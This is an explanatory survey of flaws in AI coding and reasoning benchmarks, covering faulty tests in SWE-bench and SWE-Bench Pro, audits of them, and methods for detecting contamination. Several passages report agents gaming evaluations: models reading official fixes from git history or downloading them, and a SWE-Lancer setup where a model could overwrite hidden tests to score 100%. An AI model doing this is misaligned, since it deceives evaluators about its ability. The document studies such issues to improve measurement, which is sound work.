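Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, looked for false passes in the original SWE-bench. They examined 251 patches that had passed all the tests. GPT-4 had written them using SWE-agent, a program that lets a model read and edit files. Three of the researchers compared each patch with the gold patch. They judged 32 patches incorrect and 37 incomplete, and found that nine changed different files or functions from the gold patch. They attributed these 78 passes, 31% of the total, to weak tests. In another 82 cases, the issue or the comments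 on it already contained the solution. These cases gave the model a shortcut but don't show that the tests were weak, since the resulting patch may be correct.

Some of the 78 are less convincing than others. A programmer can often fix a bug in more than one place, so a change to a different file isn't necessarily wrong. Reading two patches side by side is also a fallible way to tell whether they do the same thing, and one of the paper's examples of an incorrect patch looks doubtful. The task was to let Python go through a certain kind of set in reverse order. The researchers objected that the model's patch reversed only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the gold patch reversed the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python gives its keys in reverse, so the two patches, as the paper describes them, should behave the same way.

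The paper gives two corrected scores for SWE-agent, 3.97% and 5.49%, in place of the published 12.47%. The two seem to differ in how they treat 35 patches that the leaderboard counted as successes but whose logs did not confirm that every test had passed. The researchers left these patches out of their analysis. Counting them as failures gives 3.97% (91 of 2,294), and counting them as successes gives 5.49% (126 of 2,294). Both scores deduct the patches whose solution was in the issue as well as the 78 that the researchers blamed on weak tests. Deducting only those 78 would give about 9.1%.

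The screening for SWE-bench Verified removed some of these tasks but not all. Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 (22%) of the same system's 112 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified to be incorrect or incomplete.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests for a task, then ran them on the gold patch and on patches that had passed the original tests. When a patch behaved differently from the gold patch, two researchers with experience in software testing decided whether the original tests were at fault.

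In one task from seaborn, a library for drawing charts, a function had to handle missing data in two columns, *x* and *y*. One system's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and stopped with an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed because the original test removed values from both columns and left them the same length. When Yu and colleagues removed a value from *x* alone, the patch failed. A user with real data would probably have hit the same error quickly.

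The new tests showed that the original tests were too weak in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (5.2%) and had passed 92 wrong patches. Yu and colleagues also found a fault in the code that reads the test results. When a test's name and result appeared on separate lines, the code could record a line of description as the test's name. This caused errors in the lists of required tests for 271 tasks, and correcting them exposed 79 wrong patches. Counting each patch once, 169 had wrongly passed. The corrections changed the rank of 11 of the 45 systems on the leaderboard, and the leading system dropped from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying with the system that had been second.

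The 5.2% is best read as a minimum, because the method needs at least one patch that has passed, and no system had yet solved 18% of the tasks. It also depends on GPT-4o generating the right test. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) summarizes more recent work on a tool, SWE-ABS, that found more problems. Its developers generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. On the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified, these tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted.

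However, stronger tests can bring back the opposite fault of rejecting correct patches. Both the issue and common sense require the seaborn function to work when only *x* has a gap. But if a new test also checks behavior that the gold patch happens to have and the issue never mentions, it would reject a good patch that behaves differently. Yu and colleagues guarded against this by having people review the differences. An auditor who treats every difference from the gold patch as an error would overcount false passes.

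### OpenAI's February 2026 audit

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months, and OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to flaws in the benchmark. It selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, according to its report *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

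The auditors found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one solution. For example, a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, requires diagrams to show the types a programmer has declared. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the original programmer wrote as part of their own solution and which does not appear in the issue. A patch that draws the right diagrams without a function of that name fails before any test of the diagrams runs.

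In 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for things the issue had not asked for. For example, one pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues with the same function. The task description covers only the third, a missing root in certain equations, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue described but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of tasks had miscellaneous faults.

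These shares correspond to about 49, 26 and 7 tasks, or 82 in all, which is 16.4% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The 59.4% rate applies only to the 138 tasks that OpenAI reviewed, but some readers applied it to the whole benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, for example, reported that at least 59.4% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. That would be 297 tasks, including 215 of the 362 that OpenAI did not review. But o3 solved those 362 tasks consistently, which it could hardly have done if most of them rejected correct solutions. The rate is high among the 138 because they are the tasks a strong model fails, and selecting tasks this way concentrates faulty items, as HLE's filter did.

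The true rate could still be higher than 16.4%. Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so tasks with weak tests would mostly be among the 362. The 362 may also include some tasks with unfair tests, if o3 had seen the original fix in training and reproduced the details that the tests require. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks had errors, and now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

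Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines, for example because a test needs internet access. Other evaluators had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so the problem is partly incompatibility between the tasks and the machines. Developers have handled such tasks differently. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's score came from 477 tasks and Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 489.

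All 82 faulty tasks had passed the 2024 review, in which any one of three developers could have removed them. One reason may be that OpenAI kept tasks rated 1, meaning a minor problem. The 2024 reviewers also had to imagine the solutions a test might reject. By 2026, OpenAI had 64 attempts at each task by a much stronger model. When a capable model repeatedly fails at the same line of a test, that is a good clue to what is wrong with the test.

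### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI whose builders had tried to prevent these faults. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts turned each raw issue and its surrounding material into a problem statement and a list of requirements, including the names of necessary functions where appropriate. People also checked that the tests were relevant and gave the same result each time.

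In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' pass rate on them had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In the first review, AI agents with access to the code and the ability to run the tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarized the two results as roughly 30%.

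Since both procedures covered the same 286 tasks, at least 163 (200 + 249 − 286), or 22% of the benchmark, must have failed both. OpenAI also reports that the engineers' judgments about the kind of fault overlapped with the agents' chosen categories in 74% of cases. The two differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

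The July audit renamed the February categories, changing "narrow" tests to "overly strict tests" and "wide" tests to "underspecified prompts". The second change moves the blame from the tests to the instructions, but the fault is the same, because one could repair the sympy task either by removing tests or by describing all three issues. OpenAI also listed misleading prompts, which point the model towards behavior that the tests reject. The discrepancy can be as small as one space versus two, as in a task that The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue.

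OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it. Other people had also been reporting faults in the benchmark. A revised version, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, started from 119 tasks with publicly reported problems. Its makers changed 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow, according to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*.

Scale AI then rechecked its own benchmark with Reflection AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report repairing 391 of the 731 tasks and removing 89.

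| Main fault | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 | False fail |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | False fail |
| The tests check too little | 1 | 33 | False pass |
| The instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | Task too easy |
| Fault in the grading files or the environment | 228 | 19 | Mostly false fail |
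| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them were broken. In 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the grading files, often just to run the relevant tests instead of the whole project's tests. The first three rows are closest to what OpenAI was looking for and total 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark. That is close to the 27.4% that OpenAI's agents identified, although the two teams may not have identified the same tasks.

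In one of the repaired tasks, the instructions told the model to fall back on the name of an app's folder. Two systems reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample" because the gold patch removes the ".app" ending, a step the instructions hadn't mentioned. In one of the discarded tasks, the model had to add a cache, a store of recent results. The tests covered only error cases, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed.

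Dan and colleagues checked each rewritten instruction by giving it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch. They kept the new wording only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This directly tests whether the instructions contain enough information, and it would have caught the scikit-learn and pylint tasks. The best system passes 99.4% of the revised set, so almost none of the tasks can now be impossible. The figure doesn't measure how many wrong solutions would also pass.

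### How far OpenAI counts as an outsider

OpenAI's reviews of SWE-bench in 2024 and SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026 were both outside audits, although the SWE-bench team joined OpenAI in releasing SWE-bench Verified. In the February 2026 audit, a builder rechecked its own benchmark.

OpenAI had something to gain each time. The 2024 review doubled GPT-4o's score. In February, The Decoder pointed out a possible strategic motive, since calling a benchmark contaminated casts doubt on rivals' scores, especially those of open-source model makers. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported that the July audit came out alongside a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The February audit's method also favored OpenAI, intentionally or not. It selected its 138 tasks based on the failures of OpenAI's own o3, so it would have left out any task that o3 passed but a competitor's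 model unfairly failed.

On the other hand, OpenAI published findings that reflected badly on itself. It had selected and certified the tasks it criticized in February, and it gave examples of its own GPT-5.2 reproducing fixes from memory. In July it had to withdraw its recommendation of a rival's benchmark. A company that only wanted to discredit that benchmark would not normally have recommended it first.

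People with different interests reached similar results. Scale AI had an interest in defending SWE-Bench Pro, but it changed or removed about a quarter of the benchmark's tasks for the faults that OpenAI had described. Yu and colleagues, at universities in Shenzhen and Illinois, found false passes that OpenAI's first review had not been designed to catch. OpenAI's 2024 announcement thanks Tao Lin, who is not listed as an author of either the announcement or SWE-bench, for first pointing out many of the problems with SWE-bench.

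An auditor's motives matter less if others can check the work. In 2024 OpenAI released all the developers' annotations, so anyone can look up why a task was dropped. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

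### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues describe these faults more generally in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers benchmarks where a model acts through tools. A benchmark score measures ability only if the benchmark has both *task validity* and *outcome validity*. Task validity means that a model can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the model succeeded.

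Outcome validity and task validity can each fail in two ways. Outcome validity fails when a correct solution is marked wrong, as can happen in the pylint task, or when an incorrect one is marked right, as can happen in the seaborn task. Task validity fails when a model can succeed without the ability to find a solution, because the issue already contains one, or when no amount of ability would solve the task, because necessary information is missing.

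KernelBench, which tests models on writing small programs for graphics chips, illustrates a failure of outcome validity. Its grader feeds random numbers to the model's program and to a correct one, and compares the results. The numbers change from run to run, but the size of the input and its layout in memory stay the same, so a program that works only for that size and layout passes. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of such programs from earlier work and found that the benchmark had overstated the share that were correct by about 31 percentage points.

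Zhu and colleagues' most extreme case of poor task validity is SWE-Lancer, a set of programming tasks from paid freelance work. The tests were in a password-protected archive on the same machine as the model. Without the password, a model could still list the files in the archive and overwrite them, for instance with a test that always passes. It could then score 100% without doing any of the work. Zhu and colleagues class this as a failure of task validity because the setup didn't keep the model away from the tests. One could equally call it a failure of outcome validity, because the grader passes work that was never done.

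They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven failed on task validity, and seven failed on outcome validity. Eight had weaknesses in design or implementation that their developers did not acknowledge.

### Audits that look only at failures

Computer-use benchmarks, in which a model operates websites and desktop programs, have similar problems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 recorded attempts that five such benchmarks had scored as failures. Two AI models reviewed all the attempts, and two groups of people independently checked 104 of them, including every attempt on which the models disagreed. The paper concludes that 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%) were not the tested model's fault. In 16 the model had done what the task asked, and in seven the task was broken. One of the broken tasks asked for the computer's battery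 percentage to be displayed, but the simulated computer had no battery.

With only 150 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong verdicts runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. The verdicts were also hard to judge, and on the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, the share judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer. The auditors found no wrong verdicts among 24 attempts from WorkArena, which checks records in a business database, but five among 23 from WebArena, which mostly checks answers and web pages against fixed rules.

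Dong and colleagues say their audit can't detect false passes, because they didn't examine any passes. Every error they found in their WebArena sample was a correct answer that the grader had rejected, which makes the benchmark look too strict. But Zhu and colleagues had already found WebArena too lenient. It accepted answers padded with irrelevant material and, on some tasks, an empty reply, which raised scores by up to 5.2%. A reader of only one of these papers could be wrong about whether WebArena scores are too high or too low.

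If *S* is the reported score, *a* is the share of recorded failures that should have been passes, and *b* is the share of recorded passes that should have been failures, then the corrected score is *S*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *S*)*a*. Suppose a model scores 40% and an audit of its failures finds that 10% of them should have been passes. If every recorded pass was correct, the corrected score is 46%. If 15% of the passes should have been failures, the two kinds of error cancel out and the corrected score is still 40%. An audit of failures alone measures *a* but not *b*, so it can only raise the score.

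The same limit applies to OpenAI's February audit, which started from tasks that o3 often failed. It applies in reverse to SWE-Bench+ and UTBoost, which examined patches that had passed and so could only lower scores. To estimate the net error, an auditor would have to check random samples of both passes and failures from the same models on the same tasks.

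## Test answers that models have already seen

OpenAI gave two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Some tasks were broken, and the benchmark was contaminated, because the models OpenAI tested could recite parts of it from memory.

People use the word "contamination" for three different things. The most familiar is having test items in the training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, and benchmark files and discussions of individual questions circulate on the web. A model can also learn an answer from the source the benchmark took it from. For example, training data may include the original fixes from the code projects behind SWE-bench, even if the developer removed every copy of SWE-bench itself.

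A model can sometimes find the answer during the test, even if its training data contained nothing about the test. A model with a web browser may find a page that reprints the question. Dong and colleagues call this search-time contamination. A model working at a command line may find the official fix in the project's saved history.

A developer may also train a model on close variants of the test items. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026), researchers had a language model reword the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set, keeping the numbers and answers, and then trained other models on the reworded questions. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) cites earlier findings that reworded items still raise scores but escape software that searches training data for matching strings of words.

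### Where contamination begins

If a model learned from a chemistry textbook that printed a quiz question about the atmosphere's main gas along with its answer, testing the model on that question would be contamination. Learning from the textbook that air is mostly nitrogen would also help the model, but that isn't contamination, because the question is meant to test whether the model knows this fact, and a model that knows it can answer any question about it. Most of MMLU's virology questions came from a textbook, so a model could have seen them without ever seeing MMLU.

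One way to distinguish contamination from practice is to ask whether the exposure helps a model more with a particular test item than with a new item that tests the same ability. By that standard, seeing a reworded copy of a word problem from the test counts as contamination because the answer carries over, while seeing a thousand new problems of the same type is practice. Heavy practice on one type of problem can still make scores misleading, since the model may do better on GSM8K than on other mathematics of similar difficulty.

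Contamination is harder to judge when a model may have learned a detail from release notes. One task in SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and its tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, which OpenAI attributes to knowledge of Django's release notes. A programmer who follows Django closely might remember the same thing, and nobody would call that cheating. It still counts as contamination here because the hidden tests check for the parameter's name, and knowing that name wouldn't help with a different bug.

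Looking things up is also hard to classify because, as Dong and colleagues point out, on the live web it is part of the ability being tested. An agent asked for a restaurant's opening hours is doing its job when it searches for them, but not when it takes them from the benchmark's answer file.

### A freshly written twin

Few developers disclose their training data, so outsiders mostly have to infer from a model's behavior whether it has already seen a test's answers. The most direct method is to write a new test as similar as possible to the original and see whether the model does worse on it.

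Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. Their team at Scale AI paid people to write a new set of problems, GSM1k, without help from a language model. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote others that needed a given number of steps. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Finally, the team dropped problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. Of the 2,108 problems it started with, 1,205 remained.

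A lower score on the new test points to memorization only if the two tests are equally hard. Nineteen people tried to pick out one GSM1k problem from four GSM8K problems and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set may be slightly easier. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference between scores on the two sets for two models trained before GSM8K came out. This is weaker evidence, because one of the models was GPT-2, whose largest version solved less than 1% of either set.

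| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap (points) | Gap with a different prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | 4.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

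The largest gaps, about 8 points, were in small models, and the strongest models of the time had almost none. With tests of this size, a model that solves about 80% of the problems could show a 3-point gap by chance. The prompt can also affect the gap. Under the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math appeared to do better on the new problems, but it was solving only a fifth of them, probably because the grader didn't recognize the format of its answers. With a different prompt, it solved 76% of GSM8K and had one of the largest gaps. Patterns across a family of models are more convincing than single results, and Zhang and colleagues found them in the Phi and Mistral families.

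A gap could have causes other than leaked test items. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models with larger gaps also assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test set, as they would if they had memorized it. They tended to, but the rank correlation was a modest 0.36 (the paper's abstract gives the same number as *r*²). Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but assigned the test set a fairly low probability. The team suspects that its synthetic training data exposed the model to the reasoning for GSM8K problems but not to the problems themselves. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model scores best on GSM8K could also produce a gap without any leak.

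A model may have memorized test answers even if it shows no gap. Suppose a model can solve a share *g* of new problems and has memorized the answers to a share *m* of the public test. Its public score is *g* + *m*(1 − *g*), so the gap is *m*(1 − *g*). Llama 3 8B Instruct fails 31% of new problems, so its gap of 6.2 points would correspond to about 20% of the test memorized (0.062 ÷ 0.31). GPT-4o fails only about 7%, so if it had also memorized 20% of the test, its gap would be 1.4 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A twin test therefore can't detect much memorization in a model that can already solve most of the problems.

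More recent results come from smaller models. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that SDAR-Chat models scored 2 to 7% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, with one model falling from 86.1% to 82.6%. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a different method, CoDeC, which checks whether a model becomes less confident about an item after reading other items from the same benchmark. Such examples normally raise confidence, so a drop suggests that they disrupted the model's recall of memorized text. The share of GSM8K items showing this drop ranged from 21.2% for Gemma-2-2B to 78.1% for Falcon3-3B, but was zero on a variant that redefined the arithmetic operators.

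The paper's conclusion that memorized text is the only remaining explanation for the difference is too strong, because the examples in the variant could also help the model work out what the new operators mean. That would raise its confidence whether or not it had memorized the original questions.

### Scores before and after the training cutoff

An easier method uses tests that come out every year, such as competitions. A model can't have trained on a competition held after its training data ends, so a sharp drop in its scores on newer problems suggests that it memorized some of the older ones.

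*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, published before and after the model's training data ended in July 2024. The model solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% of the 30 problems from 2025. The researchers attribute most of the drop to harder problems rather than to memorization. The model's reasoning reached a conclusion on 62.0% of the old problems and only 36.7% of the new ones. When it did, the answer was correct 90.3% of the time on the old problems and every time on the new ones.

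The researchers found weak evidence of memorization in another result. When the model's reasoning never reached a conclusion, it still gave the right answer on 6.6% of old problems, but on none of the 19 new ones. If the true rate on new problems were also 6.6%, the chance of seeing no correct answers would be about 27% (0.934¹⁹), so the difference could easily be luck.

The method's general weakness is that old and new items differ in more than their dates. Braun describes work in which a classifier could tell older texts from newer ones by topic and style alone, without using the language model. Comparing several models with different cutoffs would help. If the problems became harder in 2025, all the models should do worse from that year on, but if the models are remembering older items, each model's scores should fall at its own cutoff.

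### Whether a model prefers the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) introduced a test that needs no new questions. It relies on the fact that many benchmarks list their items in an arbitrary order. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file as published, then shuffles the items and repeats the calculation many times. A model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order. Without exposure, the published order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being more probable than every one of 999 shuffled versions.

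The method could detect contamination in models with as few as 1.4 billion parameters, on tests of 1,000 items that had appeared only a few times in the training data. The researchers applied it to four public models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later used the same method to check several 7-billion-parameter models for contamination from multilingual benchmarks, and reported it in every model except the base version of Gemma.

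A positive result is convincing only if the published order is arbitrary. One of the benchmarks *MEGAVERSE* flagged was XQuAD, which asks several questions about each passage. If questions about the same passage are next to each other in the file, any competent model will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, unless the tester keeps each group together when shuffling.

A negative result is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the answers. Braun notes that the test detects exposure to the benchmark as a file, so it misses items that a model saw reworded or one at a time. For example, it would not flag a model that learned SWE-bench's fixes from the original code projects.

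Braun tried to find signs of familiarity in a model's internal activations instead. The method failed to flag even models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Its one apparently significant result (p = 0.0075) was no longer significant after Braun accounted for an extra source of variation (p = 0.0745).

### Recalling a fix from its identifier

The most vivid evidence comes from asking models to reproduce details of the test. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, description, original fix and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw out details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Another model judged how much task-specific information each reply contained. Replies that looked like strong evidence of contamination were also checked to see whether GPT-5 had revealed too much in its questions.

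All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier `django__django-11099` and a request for the task's description and fix. It replied that Django's username check wrongly allowed usernames to end with a line break, and gave the corrected pattern and its line numbers. The number 11099 reveals none of this, so the model must have seen the task or its source.

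OpenAI's other two published examples are less clear. GPT-5.2 received the hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None" and produced the exact fix, which stops early if the username or password is missing. A good programmer could guess most of that from the hint, though the password check is harder to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the official fix deleted those lines, so they were in the old code that SWE-bench gives to every model. Remembering them shows that Claude had seen Astropy's code, but not necessarily the fix.

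OpenAI published examples but did not say what share of the 500 tasks the models could recall. A useful control would be to run the same test on fixes made after the models' training ended, to see how often a model can guess an answer that looks memorized. OpenAI also ran the test on SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed models only the answer options from three medical benchmarks and asked them to reconstruct the questions. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and the weakest 9.3%. Here, too, a model may infer the question without remembering it. Four drugs for the same disease narrow down what the question could be about, and the models that were best at answering questions were also best at reconstructing them.

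### Solutions left in a project's history

Exposure during a test is easier to prove because the model's commands leave a record. Programmers use a program called Git to save each change to a project, and anyone with the Git history can look up any saved version. If a SWE-bench environment contains the project's later history, a model can search it for the official fix and copy it.

This happened with IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a developer known as Xeophon discovered that the test environment held the complete Git history, including changes made after the bug report. The model had read existing solutions in that history. Its score had attracted considerable attention before the discovery.

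SWE-Bench Pro had the same weakness. In May 2026 VentureBeat reported on an audit by Datacurve, which found that the benchmark's environments included the full history and that Claude had read the official solutions in it. Datacurve had an interest in this finding because it was promoting its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE. But the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which has no rival coding test to promote, saw the same behavior. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* links to recordings of agents that searched the history or downloaded the repaired code from the internet.

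CAIS closed both routes in its own version. It replaced the real history with a single-entry one until grading and blocked access to GitHub. It warned that the standard version might still allow the same trick, and that stronger models might get around CAIS's fixes.

In mid-June 2026 the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from the repositories' history. The Decoder reports that the firm replaced it with DeepSWE, and that OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 points to 76, overtaking Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. This change doesn't measure how much copying had affected the scores, because DeepSWE also contains different tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the current ranking uses neither benchmark.

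OpenAI's February check, which had found SWE-Bench Pro less contaminated, could not have caught this problem because it tested what models remembered from training, and the solutions were in the test environment.

### How much exposure raises scores

Despite this evidence, contamination may not matter much. Models are trained on an enormous amount of text and may not retain a test item that appeared in it once. Braun notes that earlier research found a model can also memorize an item without using it to answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Llemma, a family of mathematics models with public training data. The data contained a few GSM8K problems, and the models assigned the test set a high probability, but they did hardly any better on GSM8K than on GSM1k.

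The medical results also suggest a small effect. The models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct than on the others. Even if memory caused that whole difference, it would add only about 2 points to the total score of a model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions. Without the answer options, the difference was 14.5 points, which would add nearly 4. These estimates could be too high, because questions that are easy to reconstruct may also be easy to answer, or too low, because a model may have seen many questions it failed to reconstruct.

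After CAIS closed the leak in SWE-Bench Pro, models still scored close to what their developers had reported. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in OpenAI's own agent software, compared with the 57.7% OpenAI reported. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, above the 53.4% Anthropic reported. So the leak probably contributed little to those published scores, although differences in setup could hide an effect of a few points.

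The objection is much weaker for hard or broken tasks. In the formula above, exposure adds *m*(1 − *g*), so it adds more when the model could solve fewer of the tasks without it. In the extreme case of GPT-2, the largest version solved about 1% of GSM8K in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) lists a version deliberately overfitted to public benchmarks at 98.9%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 95.6%.

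SWE-bench Verified falls between these extremes, because only some of its tasks had unfair tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If exposure explains all of those successes, it added 6.2 points to the model's score. The best published score had risen by about that much in the previous six months, so exposure could account for an apparent improvement in ability. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the 31 tasks by lucky guesses, and some may have been easier than OpenAI thought. Still, a model that has seen the original fix is more likely to pass an unfair test than one that writes a good fix of its own.

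### What publishing a test costs

Outsiders could audit MMLU, HLE and SWE-bench because the items are public, but public items can also end up in training data. Audits can add to the problem, because a convincing report of an error usually quotes the item and gives the right answer. OpenAI's report on contamination, for example, prints the official fixes for several tasks.

Zhang and colleagues kept most of GSM1k secret. Scale AI released only 50 of the problems at first, to keep models from overfitting to the rest. In one of the published problems, Janet wants to hear 20 albums by the end of the week and has just finished her twelfth on Thursday. The question is how many albums a day she must hear to finish by Saturday. The recorded answer, 4, assumes that she listens to no more on Thursday. Readers can dispute that assumption because the problem is public, but they can't check the other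 1,155. If wrong answers were more common in those problems than in GSM8K, models would score lower on them, and the difference would look like contamination.

Even a small published sample lets outsiders check a test for errors. If the 50 problems were a random sample and an auditor found no errors in them, the error rate for the full set would probably be below 6% (the usual rule of thumb is 3 divided by the number checked). This would rule out a badly faulty test, but not one with about as many errors as MMLU. The estimate fails if the builders published only their best problems.

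Builders can publish the questions and withhold the answers. MedMCQA, a medical benchmark, does this with its official test set, which researchers can use only by submitting their models' answers for scoring. Outsiders can find unclear questions but can't check the answer key for errors. Builders can also delay publication. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k in full by June 2025, or earlier if three open models from separate lineages reached 95%. They reasoned that grade-school problems would probably be too easy to be useful by then. With such a delay, outsiders could check the test only after people had made most of the decisions based on its scores.

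OpenAI recommends putting test files behind a password and adding a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the files in training data and remove them. People can still inspect the items. But the marker works only if developers filter for it, and it doesn't help with copies that lack it, such as the original fixes on GitHub.

Keeping questions secret also has limits, because testing a model through a company's online service means sending the company the questions. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies typically don't train on such questions, but they held back a few finished problems in case they needed to check.

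## How auditors find errors and how often they are right

The most direct way to find a benchmark's errors is to have experts read every item, but few auditors have the resources to do that. Most use a program or a model to flag suspicious items and have people check only those. A good search has high *precision*, the share of flagged items that have errors, and high *recall*, the share of all items with errors that it flags.

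A sensible search can still have very low precision. For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, researchers looked for questions that had appeared in more than one year with different official answers. Their program flagged 27 groups of questions, but only two contained a real conflict, a precision of about 7%. In 14 groups, the questions had the same wording but referred to different pictures, which were missing from the extracted text. In nine, the answers differed only in spacing or punctuation.

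Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the total number of errors, including any that nobody has found. Auditors usually measure it against a list of errors that someone else compiled, and that list may be incomplete.

### Reading every item

RVL-CDIP is a set of 400,000 scanned pages that became public through lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Models must sort the pages into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. Larson and Leach (2026) report in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* that they checked every page.

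RVL-CDIP's builders never published category definitions, so the auditors wrote their own. They read 1,000 pages from each category and described what they found. Where two categories overlapped, they checked how the disputed pages were already labeled. For example, scanned checks made up 8.8% of the "budget" pages they read and 3.8% of the "invoice" pages, so they decided checks belong under "budget".

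Seven volunteer undergraduates then worked through the whole set over about two years. Each batch they received contained 1,000 pages from a single category, and they marked whether each page met the criteria with "yes", "no" or "unsure". The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" and a sample of the "yes" answers.

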